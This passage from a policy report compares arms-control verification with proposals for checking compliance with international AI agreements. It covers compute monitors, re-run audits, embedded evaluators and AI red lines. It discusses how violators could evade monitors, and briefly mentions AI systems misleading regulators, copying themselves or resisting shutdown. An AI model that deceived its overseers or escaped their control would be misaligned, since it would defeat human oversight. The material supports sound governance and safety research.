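The American concern that inspections would expose company secrets looks weaker. Tucker calls it a clear overstatement, because visits were limited to seven and the host controlled access. He adds that American negotiators had demanded some of the weaknesses that Washington later criticised. But the limits that protected companies also made a visit less likely to uncover anything, so his argument answers concerns about secrecy better than concerns about detection.

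Ward thinks the talks would have failed even without the American rejection. In his view, the 1994 mandate had built failure into the process, and states that wanted to weaken the convention would have blocked any agreement until they got their way. Littlewood argues that the draft was further from completion than some later accounts claim, weaker than its supporters suggested and stronger than its detractors said. No delegation endorsed the whole text that July, and 28 states asked for 87 changes, some of them contradictory. Littlewood still holds the United States chiefly responsible for the collapse.

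The evidence fits Littlewood's view best. Support for Tóth's text just before the American speech looks strong, and even Iran, Cuba and India had become more flexible, but Rissanen reports a suspicion among diplomats that some delegations endorsed the text to score easy points because they expected Washington to reject it. Former officials also disagree about whether a different American president would have accepted it. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, claimed that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, wrote that it would have embraced the protocol.

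The other states decided not to finish the agreement alone. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, and diplomats expected Russia and China to stay out if the United States did. The protocol's supporters would then have been left policing one another. An AI agreement without the United States and China would have the same problem. The session ended in the early hours of 18 August without an agreed report, and BWC members did not set up a working group to return to verification until 2022.

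### Why most alarms would be false

Mahley's doubt about detection depends partly on how rare violations are. Suppose inspectors visit 10,000 sites, of which 10 are breaking the rules. A visit raises an alarm at 80 per cent of the sites in violation, but also at 5 per cent of the honest ones. These figures are invented for illustration. They give

true alarms = 10 × 0.80 = 8

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

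Only 8 of roughly 508 alarms are correct, or 1.6 per cent. An alarm still raises the chance that a site is in violation from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 63. But if inspectors treated each alarm as proof, they would wrongly accuse some 500 companies and universities.

They could instead send a new team to every site that failed the first check, and a third team to those that failed the second. If the checks are equally accurate and their results are independent, the numbers change quickly.

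| Checks failed in a row | Sites in violation | Honest sites | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Two | 6.4 | 25 | 20% |
| Three | 5.1 | 1.2 | 80% |

Each extra check also clears some guilty sites, and by the third check the inspectors have cleared almost half of them. They could instead visit every site twice and count a single failure as an alarm. That would catch 96 per cent of the violators but raise the number of false alarms to about 970.

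The assumption that the checks are independent is also doubtful. An honest vaccine plant with a high-containment room and equipment for drying microbes may look suspicious to every team that visits. In that case, most of the 500 false alarms would remain after all three checks. Inspectors do better with different kinds of evidence. Suppose purchase records look suspicious at half the sites in violation and at 1 per cent of honest sites, whatever the visits find. If inspectors follow up only where both the visit and the records look suspicious, they are left with 4 sites in violation and 5 honest ones.

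A tip from a defector helps even more. If it leads inspectors to estimate a 1 in 10 chance that a particular laboratory is in violation, a single alarm there raises that estimate to 64 per cent. Defectors revealed the scale of the Soviet programme, so Russia's proposal to exclude their evidence would have denied inspectors the information they needed most.

None of this helps with sites that inspectors never visit. If 6 of the 10 sites in violation were undeclared, the first round would produce about 3 true alarms and the same 500 false ones. The draft protocol also would not have allowed anything close to a full round. If the United States had declared 350 sites, seven random visits a year would have given each site a 2 per cent chance of being chosen each year. Visits on that scale could encourage honest declarations, but members would have had to rely on the investigations to search for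 hidden weapons work.

AI inspectors might have an easier task if they only needed to check buildings. If there were 1,000 large data centres, the top of Baker's range for 2023, and one violator, the same test would produce about 50 false alarms, few enough to follow up. Checking the computing jobs run inside them would be harder. Software that screened a million jobs a year and wrongly flagged 1 per cent would produce 10,000 false alarms, and every follow-up could expose a company's work.

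### Three inspections or seven

The number of missed violations a government will accept is a political question, and the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on an answer in 1963. They had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists uncertainty about verification among the problems in the talks.

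Much of that uncertainty concerned underground tests, which seismometers could not always distinguish from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. By early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. It had first wanted 10 to 20, according to *84.30 Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (1984).

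A rough calculation suggests what was at stake. Suppose that 100 tremors a year remained unexplained and that ten of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random and could always recognise a test when they got there, the chance of finding at least one with three inspections would be

1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98) ≈ 27 per cent

Three inspections would have given about a 27 per cent chance of catching at least one secret test, and seven would have given about 53 per cent. If there were only one secret test, the chances would be 3 and 7 per cent. Inspectors would do better than this because they would go to the most suspicious tremors first. The four extra visits would have made a real difference, but physicists could not have told the two governments whether 27 per cent was too low or 53 per cent was enough.

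Daley also argues that both numbers in the actual dispute were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

Technical arguments could prolong such disputes. A state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. How well this worked would depend on the geology, the construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley explains that opponents of a test ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to cheating and treat any remaining possibility of it as a reason to reject the treaty. He expects opponents of limits on AI computing to do the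 same.

### How high a chance of detection

Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, described a less demanding standard to the Senate in 1988. Verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side any benefit from the violation. Verification could meet this standard even if inspectors missed small violations.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) also warns against planning for the worst case. The more a technology could do in an enemy's hands, the harder governments find it to dismiss their worst fears about it. Americans, for example, never quite stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. Panda and McKeon say that AI writers often fail to distinguish the IAEA's checks on civilian material from arms-control verification, in which rivals check each other. They argue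 that politics has been a greater obstacle than technology in both.

Their warning is sound for large arsenals, where a few hidden warheads would change little. It is less convincing for AI if one secret training run could give a state a lasting lead. A simple model of deterrence shows why. Let G be what a state gains if it cheats unnoticed, L what it loses if caught, and p the chance of being caught. Cheating does not pay on average if

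p > G ÷ (G + L)

If a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, inspectors need a better than even chance of detection to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need a chance above 90 per cent. Governments can therefore accept weaker inspections if they agree on heavier penalties, or if the forbidden activity offers little advantage. The model leaves out how states estimate the chance of detection, and a government that underestimates it may cheat anyway.

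Demanding near-certainty also has a drawback. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt. Domestic opponents then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Mahley raised both concerns in his speech, objecting to what inspectors might learn in the United States and to how little they would find elsewhere.

The IAEA publishes numerical goals for its checks, but AI verification proposals tend not to set any. Shavit's formula for chip inspections, which Baker adapted, comes closest because it includes the probability of catching a violation, though governments would have to choose that probability. Daley imagines an American-Chinese agreement under which each side declares large training runs in advance. He asks how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability,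 but does not answer.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes as its leading example a rule that would let states widely deploy powerful models only after evaluating the risks to international security and judging them manageable. To apply Nitze's standard, negotiators would have to decide how long an unevaluated model could be in use before discovery came too late. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research now could reduce the costs and security concerns that hinder agreements. If checks cost less, governments could pay for enough of them to raise the chance of detection, though they would still have to agree on how high that chance should be.

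*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure how demanding a treaty's verification is. It starts from the observation that not all verification tools are equal and considers, among other things, how many inspection mechanisms a treaty has. The work came out of a two-day event in April 2026, where about 60 specialists and students worked with data on past treaties. Such a measure would help in comparing treaties, but it would not give the probability of detecting a violation. Tóth's draft, for example, included declarations, clarification procedures, visits and investigations, yet random visits would still have missed nearly every violator.

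Specialists could do some of the groundwork before governments are ready to negotiate. Panda and McKeon propose an expert exchange on verification and want technical work to begin even if an agreement seems unlikely. Nuclear testing provides two precedents. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and an international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods later used in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI is changing too fast for work that takes decades, so Daley suggests short rounds of national or unofficial trials. Experts would agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test, have others reproduce the results, and report the margin of error.

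Trials of this kind could show that a method finds a hidden training run nine times out of ten. Governments would still have to justify the one-in-ten chance of missing a run to their own legislatures, which may be one reason negotiators prefer words like "adequate" to a percentage.

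## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Better inspections tend to reveal more about the host, which was half of the American case against the BWC protocol. AI companies have a great deal to protect, above all their models' weights. Computer scientists have proposed chips that record their own work and mathematical proofs that reveal only their conclusion. Any new ideas that outsiders brought to arms control are probably among these. But negotiators and weapons physicists had worked on the same problem since the 1980s, and several of the AI designs resemble theirs.

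### How inspectors learned to see less

The simplest protection is a promise of secrecy. States' declarations to the IAEA are confidential, and Krawec thinks AI developers might accept hardware inventories more readily if those were confidential too. But such a promise doesn't limit what inspectors see, and some inspectors may come from a rival country.

The CWC therefore lets the host of a challenge inspection manage the inspectors' access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present. It may also ask inspectors to enter only a share of the buildings, which they pick at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is not used for a banned purpose. No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, so experience with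 these rules comes from practice runs. Nuclear inspectors have accepted similar limits at working plants. Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, and in 2004 the IAEA agreed to verify the plant without a full view of the machines.

Under the INF Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet monitors worked at each other's missile plants, in Votkinsk and in Magna, Utah, until 2001. Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The Americans could X-ray part of each missile inside its canister, which was enough to tell the two types apart without revealing the rest of the design. They could also open eight canisters a year. Even with these limits, the two governments disagreed about how the new X-ray machine should operate, and in March 1990 the Soviet side moved three missiles out of the plant without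 a scan as a result.

Warheads are harder to check because almost any detailed radiation measurement reveals something about the design. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments with an information barrier. A detector takes the full measurement inside a closed box, a computer compares it with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and people see only a green or red light. British and Norwegian scientists later built such a device together. But both sides have to trust the box. The host worries that it stores or transmits more than the light shows, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. The two sides can build several identical boxes and let the inspector pick one to use and another to take apart, but that may not expose a fault hidden in every copy.

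Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around this in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In their test, the inspector already trusts that one warhead, the reference, is genuine, perhaps because she picked it at random from a deployed missile. She wants to know whether a second warhead, which the host has offered for dismantling, matches the reference.

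The host sends a beam of neutrons through the warhead towards a grid of detectors. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the raw counts would form a picture of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of that picture. Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should total 1,000 counts. Where the host expects 300 neutrons to arrive, it loads 700 counts, and where it expects 600, it loads 400. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000, so the inspector sees no picture of the design.

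If a fake warhead lets 450 neutrons through where a real one would let through 300, that detector's final count is 1,150 instead of 1,000. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so chance is unlikely to explain the extra 150.

The host could try to load the detectors to suit a fake warhead. It must therefore prepare two sets, and the inspector chooses at random which goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the other one. A host that has tailored one set to the fake escapes detection only if that set ends up behind the fake. The chance of escaping is 1 in 2 in one round and 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent, over five. The detectors record neutrons as bubbles in a gel, so they have no electronics to rig, and the secret picture never exists in a form that could leak.

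In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston tested the method on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. No treaty has used it. The method also requires a genuine reference item, because two identical fakes would pass.

### What the AI designs would measure

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes its two main characters, a "Prover" and a "Verifier", from the same branch of computer science. The Verifier has to confirm four things:

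- the developer trained its models and produced their outputs as it claims
- the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require
- known data centres did no undeclared work
- nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered stock of chips

A careful violator will cheat where detection is least likely. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching undeclared work in a known data centre but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, the violator will build a hidden one, and the system as a whole will have only a 30 per cent chance of catching them.

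The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which should eventually be able to cover all four points alone. Three rely on hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The paper, which draws on interviews with 18 experts, covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

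Chips that keep their own records would give inspectors the most detail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one such design, *FlexHEG*, which places a second processor, the guard, next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. Everything the AI chip receives or sends passes through the guard, which counts the operations and takes a hash of the training data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes and can't be used to reconstruct the data. If someone breaks into the case, the guard erases its secret keys and may blow fuses that disable it permanently. The guard produces a signed statement, for example that a training run used no more than a certain amount of compute. It could even support a claim that the chip ran no forbidden job, because if the declared jobs account for every operation, the chip had no capacity left for another.

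Some proposals would also have chips block a large training run until several parties approve it with cryptographic keys. No prototype exists, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what happens if one holder doesn't respond. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* urges caution with any check that can also be used for enforcement, since whoever controls it could abuse it.

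Inspectors would re-run a sample of the training to test the records that Shavit proposed. They would choose some of the intervals between saved copies of the weights, repeat the training from the start of each, and report whether the result matches the next copy.

Suppose the records cover 10,000 intervals and inspectors re-run 100 of them. If 3 per cent of the records are false, the chance of hitting at least one is

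1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

If only one interval is false, it is 1 per cent. Re-running also takes a lot of compute. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, 1 per cent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run is about 29,000 chip-days, which would keep a facility of 1,000 chips busy for a month.

Repeating a calculation also rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because chips round their results and may add them in a different order. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore requires the hashes of the recorded data to match exactly, but the recalculated numbers only have to agree within a set tolerance. The method is meant for customers who pay a company to adapt or run a model they can't inspect, so it has a commercial use without any treaty. Each recorded block can be checked separately, so many machines can share the work. For a treaty, though, inspectors would also need protection against records designed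 to pass a partial re-run, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an unsolved problem.

A re-run cannot reveal work that the developer never recorded, so the paper combines re-runs with sensors. Inspectors would use a data centre's power consumption to estimate how much computing it had done, then check that the declared jobs added up to that amount. The method resembles the IAEA's material balance and has the same weakness, because a small undeclared job could fall within the margin of error.

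*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes monitoring every connection between a data centre and the outside world, at a point where the traffic is usually unencrypted. The monitor would hash each message and send inspectors only the hashes, while the company keeps the messages. Inspectors would later pick hashes at random, and the company would have to submit the matching messages to a secure facility. The facility would replay the computation and check it against what the company declared, without inspectors ever reading the messages.

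The monitor addresses the trust problem that troubled the makers of information barriers. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides a beam, gives the company a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, so it can confirm that only hashes leave. When the monitor needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them and neither can choose the result. The two sides don't need a processor they both trust. This matters because no single technique gives enough assurance that a capable adversary hasn't tampered with a chip during design or manufacture, according to a survey of chip-checking methods by Cankaya and colleagues.

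The number of messages inspectors have to check depends on the share recorded falsely, not on the volume of traffic. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks give them a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If one in ten thousand is false, they need about 32,000 checks for the same chance.

The monitor exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The monitor would stop a company from sending out the results of secret work, but not from doing the work. Someone would have to guard the building against other connections, and the replay would take place in a separate facility.

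A cryptographic proof would need neither a replay nor a monitor on the wire. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and calculates a proof that these weights produced a certain output from a certain input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved such a calculation for a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Proving training is much harder. Abbaszadeh and colleagues, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that speed, a thousand steps would take more than ten days, and a model with 100 billion weights is ten thousand times larger. Faster methods have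 probably appeared since, but even a fast proof gives no information about computations that the developer chose not to prove.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that determined states could get around the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

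### Which of these ideas are new

The table sorts the proposals by how closely they follow earlier arms-control practice.

| AI proposal | Nearest arms-control practice | Group | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, tamper-proof cases, staff interviews | IAEA sampling, seals and interviews | Rediscovered | In use elsewhere; cases for AI servers still need design work |
| Monitor on a data centre's connections | INF monitoring at plant gates | Adapted | Design only |
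| Secure facility that reports only whether records match | Information barriers | Adapted | Trusted facilities still to be built |
| Power readings compared with declared jobs | Nuclear material balance | Adapted | Methods still in research |
| Re-running recorded training | None | No treaty precedent | Research protocols |
| Cryptographic proofs about a computation | Zero-knowledge warhead test, which no treaty has used | No treaty precedent | Tests on models far below frontier size |
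| Chips that need approval from several parties | None in a treaty | No treaty precedent | No prototype |

Re-running a computation to check the operator's account of it is the clearest case of a new idea. Inspectors can do this with software because the starting weights, the data and the code can all be copied, whereas a nuclear inspector can't enrich the same uranium a second time. No weapons treaty has had this check, which relies on the same ease of copying that makes stolen weights so hard to control.

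Chips that need outside approval to run also depart from treaty practice, because they would prevent a violation without a vote in the Security Council. Inspectors have always reported on what a state did and left the response to governments. National armed forces have long put locks on their own nuclear weapons, but no government has let a rival hold one of the keys.

Cryptographic proofs are harder to classify as borrowed or new. Glaser, Barak and Goldston brought the principle of proving compliance without revealing secrets into arms control in 2014, nine years before the main proposals for verifying AI training. The AI versions go further technically, because a proof about a computation can cover every step, whereas the 2014 test compares two physical objects.

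The ideas adapted from arms control could benefit most from its history. When the United States, Russia and the IAEA ended their joint work in 2002, they had instruments with information barriers but no agreement to use them. Engineers who build a good network monitor may also end up without an agreement to use it.

### Embedded evaluators and resident inspectors

Most of the hardware is still only proposed, but AI companies have begun to let outsiders into their offices. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during training. In his essay, which *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes at length, he cites the precedent of bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.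 Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation Apollo Research, explains why visits shortly before a model's release are not enough. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models internally, which an outsider can't judge from the model alone. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute. This is close to declaration and verification under a treaty, but neither Apollo nor Amodei based the idea of a resident inspector on arms control. Apollo takes its precedents from independent auditing in other high-risk industries,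 and Amodei took his from banking.

Anthropic started in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

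OpenAI's programme followed in November and is narrower. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agreed to a six-week pilot that covers a handful of models, selected internal tests and many records of earlier runs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and the research company Goodfire as the other two assessors. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

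| | INF monitors | IAEA inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The rival government | The agency; a state can refuse individuals | Anthropic chose the organisation | OpenAI chose the organisation and approves each person |
| What they may see | Anything leaving the plant that could hold a banned missile | Nuclear material and records; more under an Additional Protocol | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, tests and records; further requests need OpenAI's consent |
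| To whom they report | Their own government | The agency, whose Board can go to the Security Council | The public, after limited redactions | The public, after redactions; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report |
| What entitles them to be there | A treaty | A treaty and a safeguards agreement | The company's commitment | An agreement with the company |

Some of the terms that look suspicious have precedents in arms control. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest, much as countries that accept IAEA inspectors can reject individuals. Anthropic's restriction on model architecture is a form of managed access. But the companies also choose the inspecting organisation, which is unusual.

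Financial ties raise similar doubts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing costs and equipment. But Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory they have other significant business with.

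The companies have conceded more on publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared internal models and other non-public information, and each approved what METR could disclose about the information it had shared. Under the October terms, Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR may publicly question the redactions without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish. Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, but it can say what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which helps readers judge how far to trust the findings.

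Critics focus on what OpenAI's assessors cannot see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

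Gyges also objects to Anthropic's arrangement, arguing that METR has too few people, that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke the authority it has granted. The last point is the most serious. A bank can't send its supervisor away, and a state that expels IAEA inspectors has to answer to the agency's Board. If Anthropic ended METR's access, it would suffer bad publicity, which might be a strong deterrent while the public is alarmed but a weak one later.

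Even so, these evaluators have deeper access than most arms-control inspectors and may learn things that no treaty inspector could. The Americans at Votkinsk spent years outside the gate and could see only what came through it. METR's staff can follow a model during training and ask its developers what went wrong. However, their legal position is much weaker than that of most arms-control inspectors.

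AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending inspectors into laboratories and data centres to question employees and examine the hardware, while AI systems search company records for possible violations. The AI search has no treaty precedent, and it would require either trusting the company's own AI agents or letting an outside system read its files.

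An evaluator invited by an American company also cannot do what the monitors at Votkinsk did for Washington. Those monitors were American officials, so their government did not have to rely on anyone else's account of what left the plant. China would have little reason to rely on an American nonprofit's report about an American laboratory, however honest, and the United States would probably treat a Chinese equivalent the same way. To check on each other through embedded evaluators, each government would have to admit people the other had chosen. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperation between rivals carries risks, and letting a rival's experts watch a frontier model in training would be among the greater ones. The two governments may find it easier to accept a monitoring system that sends out only hashes than an evaluator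 working inside the company.

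## AI red lines compared with treaty prohibitions

Many AI researchers and former officials want governments to start by agreeing on red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that every country would prohibit. Scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 proposed five, and a campaign launched at the UN in September 2025 asked governments to agree on a set by the end of 2026. Both groups appeal to arms-control treaties, so it is fair to compare their wording with the prohibitions in those treaties.

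### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists. The signatories of the Beijing statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. They presented it to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an organiser's account of the meeting.

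Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless people expressly approve and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
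- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines

The ban on misleading regulators has a precedent in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which forbade the United States and the Soviet Union from deliberately hiding things from each other's satellites. People would have done any hiding in that case, whereas an AI system might itself hide things from its inspectors.

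IDAIS also outlined how to enforce the red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to demonstrate that their systems would not cross a red line. A country could lose access to global markets if an international audit found its rules inadequate. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asks developers to make their case to their own country's authorities and proposes an international body that could eventually set verification standards.

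Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the 2025 campaign *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It began with more than 200 prominent supporters, according to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025), and now has over 300, along with more than 90 organisations. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who brought arms-control experience to the campaign as a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

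The campaign gives examples of red lines but does not endorse any particular one, and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. It divides the examples into uses and behaviours. Uses are things people do with AI, such as putting it in charge of launching nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Behaviours are things a system can do, such as replicating itself or continuing to run after people have lost control of it. The division isn't always clear, since the list of behaviours includes "cyber malicious use".

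### What became of the 2026 deadline

The Global Call envisaged that by the end of 2026 the UN General Assembly could welcome a set of red lines and invite negotiations, or a group of willing governments could start negotiating a treaty themselves. By late November neither had happened.

The Norwegian-Finnish call specified no thresholds. Three days after its launch, the campaign's organisers, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, were still asking governments to begin negotiations "now" in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They wanted governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, until it can be done safely.

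Six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at an event hosted by President Macron on 9 November (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The companies promised outside testing and shutdown mechanisms, the second of which resembles one of the Global Call's example red lines, a ban on systems that people cannot switch off. But the signatories set no common limits on risk, and CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

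Progress at the UN was no faster. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections. But the draft concerns the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that talks on autonomous weapons, another of the campaign's examples, will continue until 2028 without a commitment to binding rules.

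On 23 November Secretary-General Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. That would set a deadline of late 2027, a year after the campaign's deadline and after Guterres has left office. He asked for a "principles-based" framework, which is looser than a list of prohibitions. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

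### How treaties define what they ban

In 1899 Germany and other states promised at The Hague not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied trenches. They had fired no projectiles, so Germany could claim it had kept to the wording.

Later treaties avoided this problem by banning purposes instead of particular devices. Under Article I of the BWC, members may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, such as protection against disease or attack. The ban applies regardless of an agent's origin or method of production, so it covers organisms made with gene-editing tools that did not exist in 1972. Article II of the CWC similarly defines a toxic chemical as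 a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Specialists call this approach the general purpose criterion.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals based on their purpose, so it also covers chemicals that are not on its lists. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret, and the agents were not listed when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. The attack still violated the convention because poisoning people is not a permitted purpose. Members agreed to add the agents to the lists in 2019.

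A ban based on purpose requires inspectors to judge intentions, which is difficult. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can hold the same culture in the same freezer, and the Soviet programme Biopreparat posed as a civilian drug organisation. Quantity can be evidence of purpose, since testing gas masks doesn't require tonnes of nerve agent. The CWC therefore supplements its general ban with three lists of chemicals that members must declare and inspectors may check, and it limits each member to one tonne of the most dangerous group. The ban still covers chemicals that are not on the lists. The BWC has no such lists, and the limits that Russia proposed during the protocol talks would have replaced its test of purpose instead of supplementing it.

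The NPT's rules depend on a member's status and on transfers, not on purpose. Members without nuclear weapons may not build a nuclear explosive even to dig a canal, because the same device would also work as a bomb. An inspector who found one would not need to determine its intended use.

A 1995 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons forbids members to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of several functions. Negotiators agreed on it before armies had made much use of such lasers. It does not forbid states to develop or own them. The loss of sight must be seriously disabling, which the protocol defines as vision worse than 20/200, measured with both eyes. The ban depends on a weapon's design and intended effect, so a laser for targeting or for disabling a tank's optical equipment does not break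 the rule if it happens to injure someone's eyes. Engineers can examine a weapon's design and measure its beam, so a violation is easier to prove than a secret intention.

### Two treaty bans and three red lines

The table compares the CWC and the laser protocol with two of the Beijing red lines and one of the campaign's examples.

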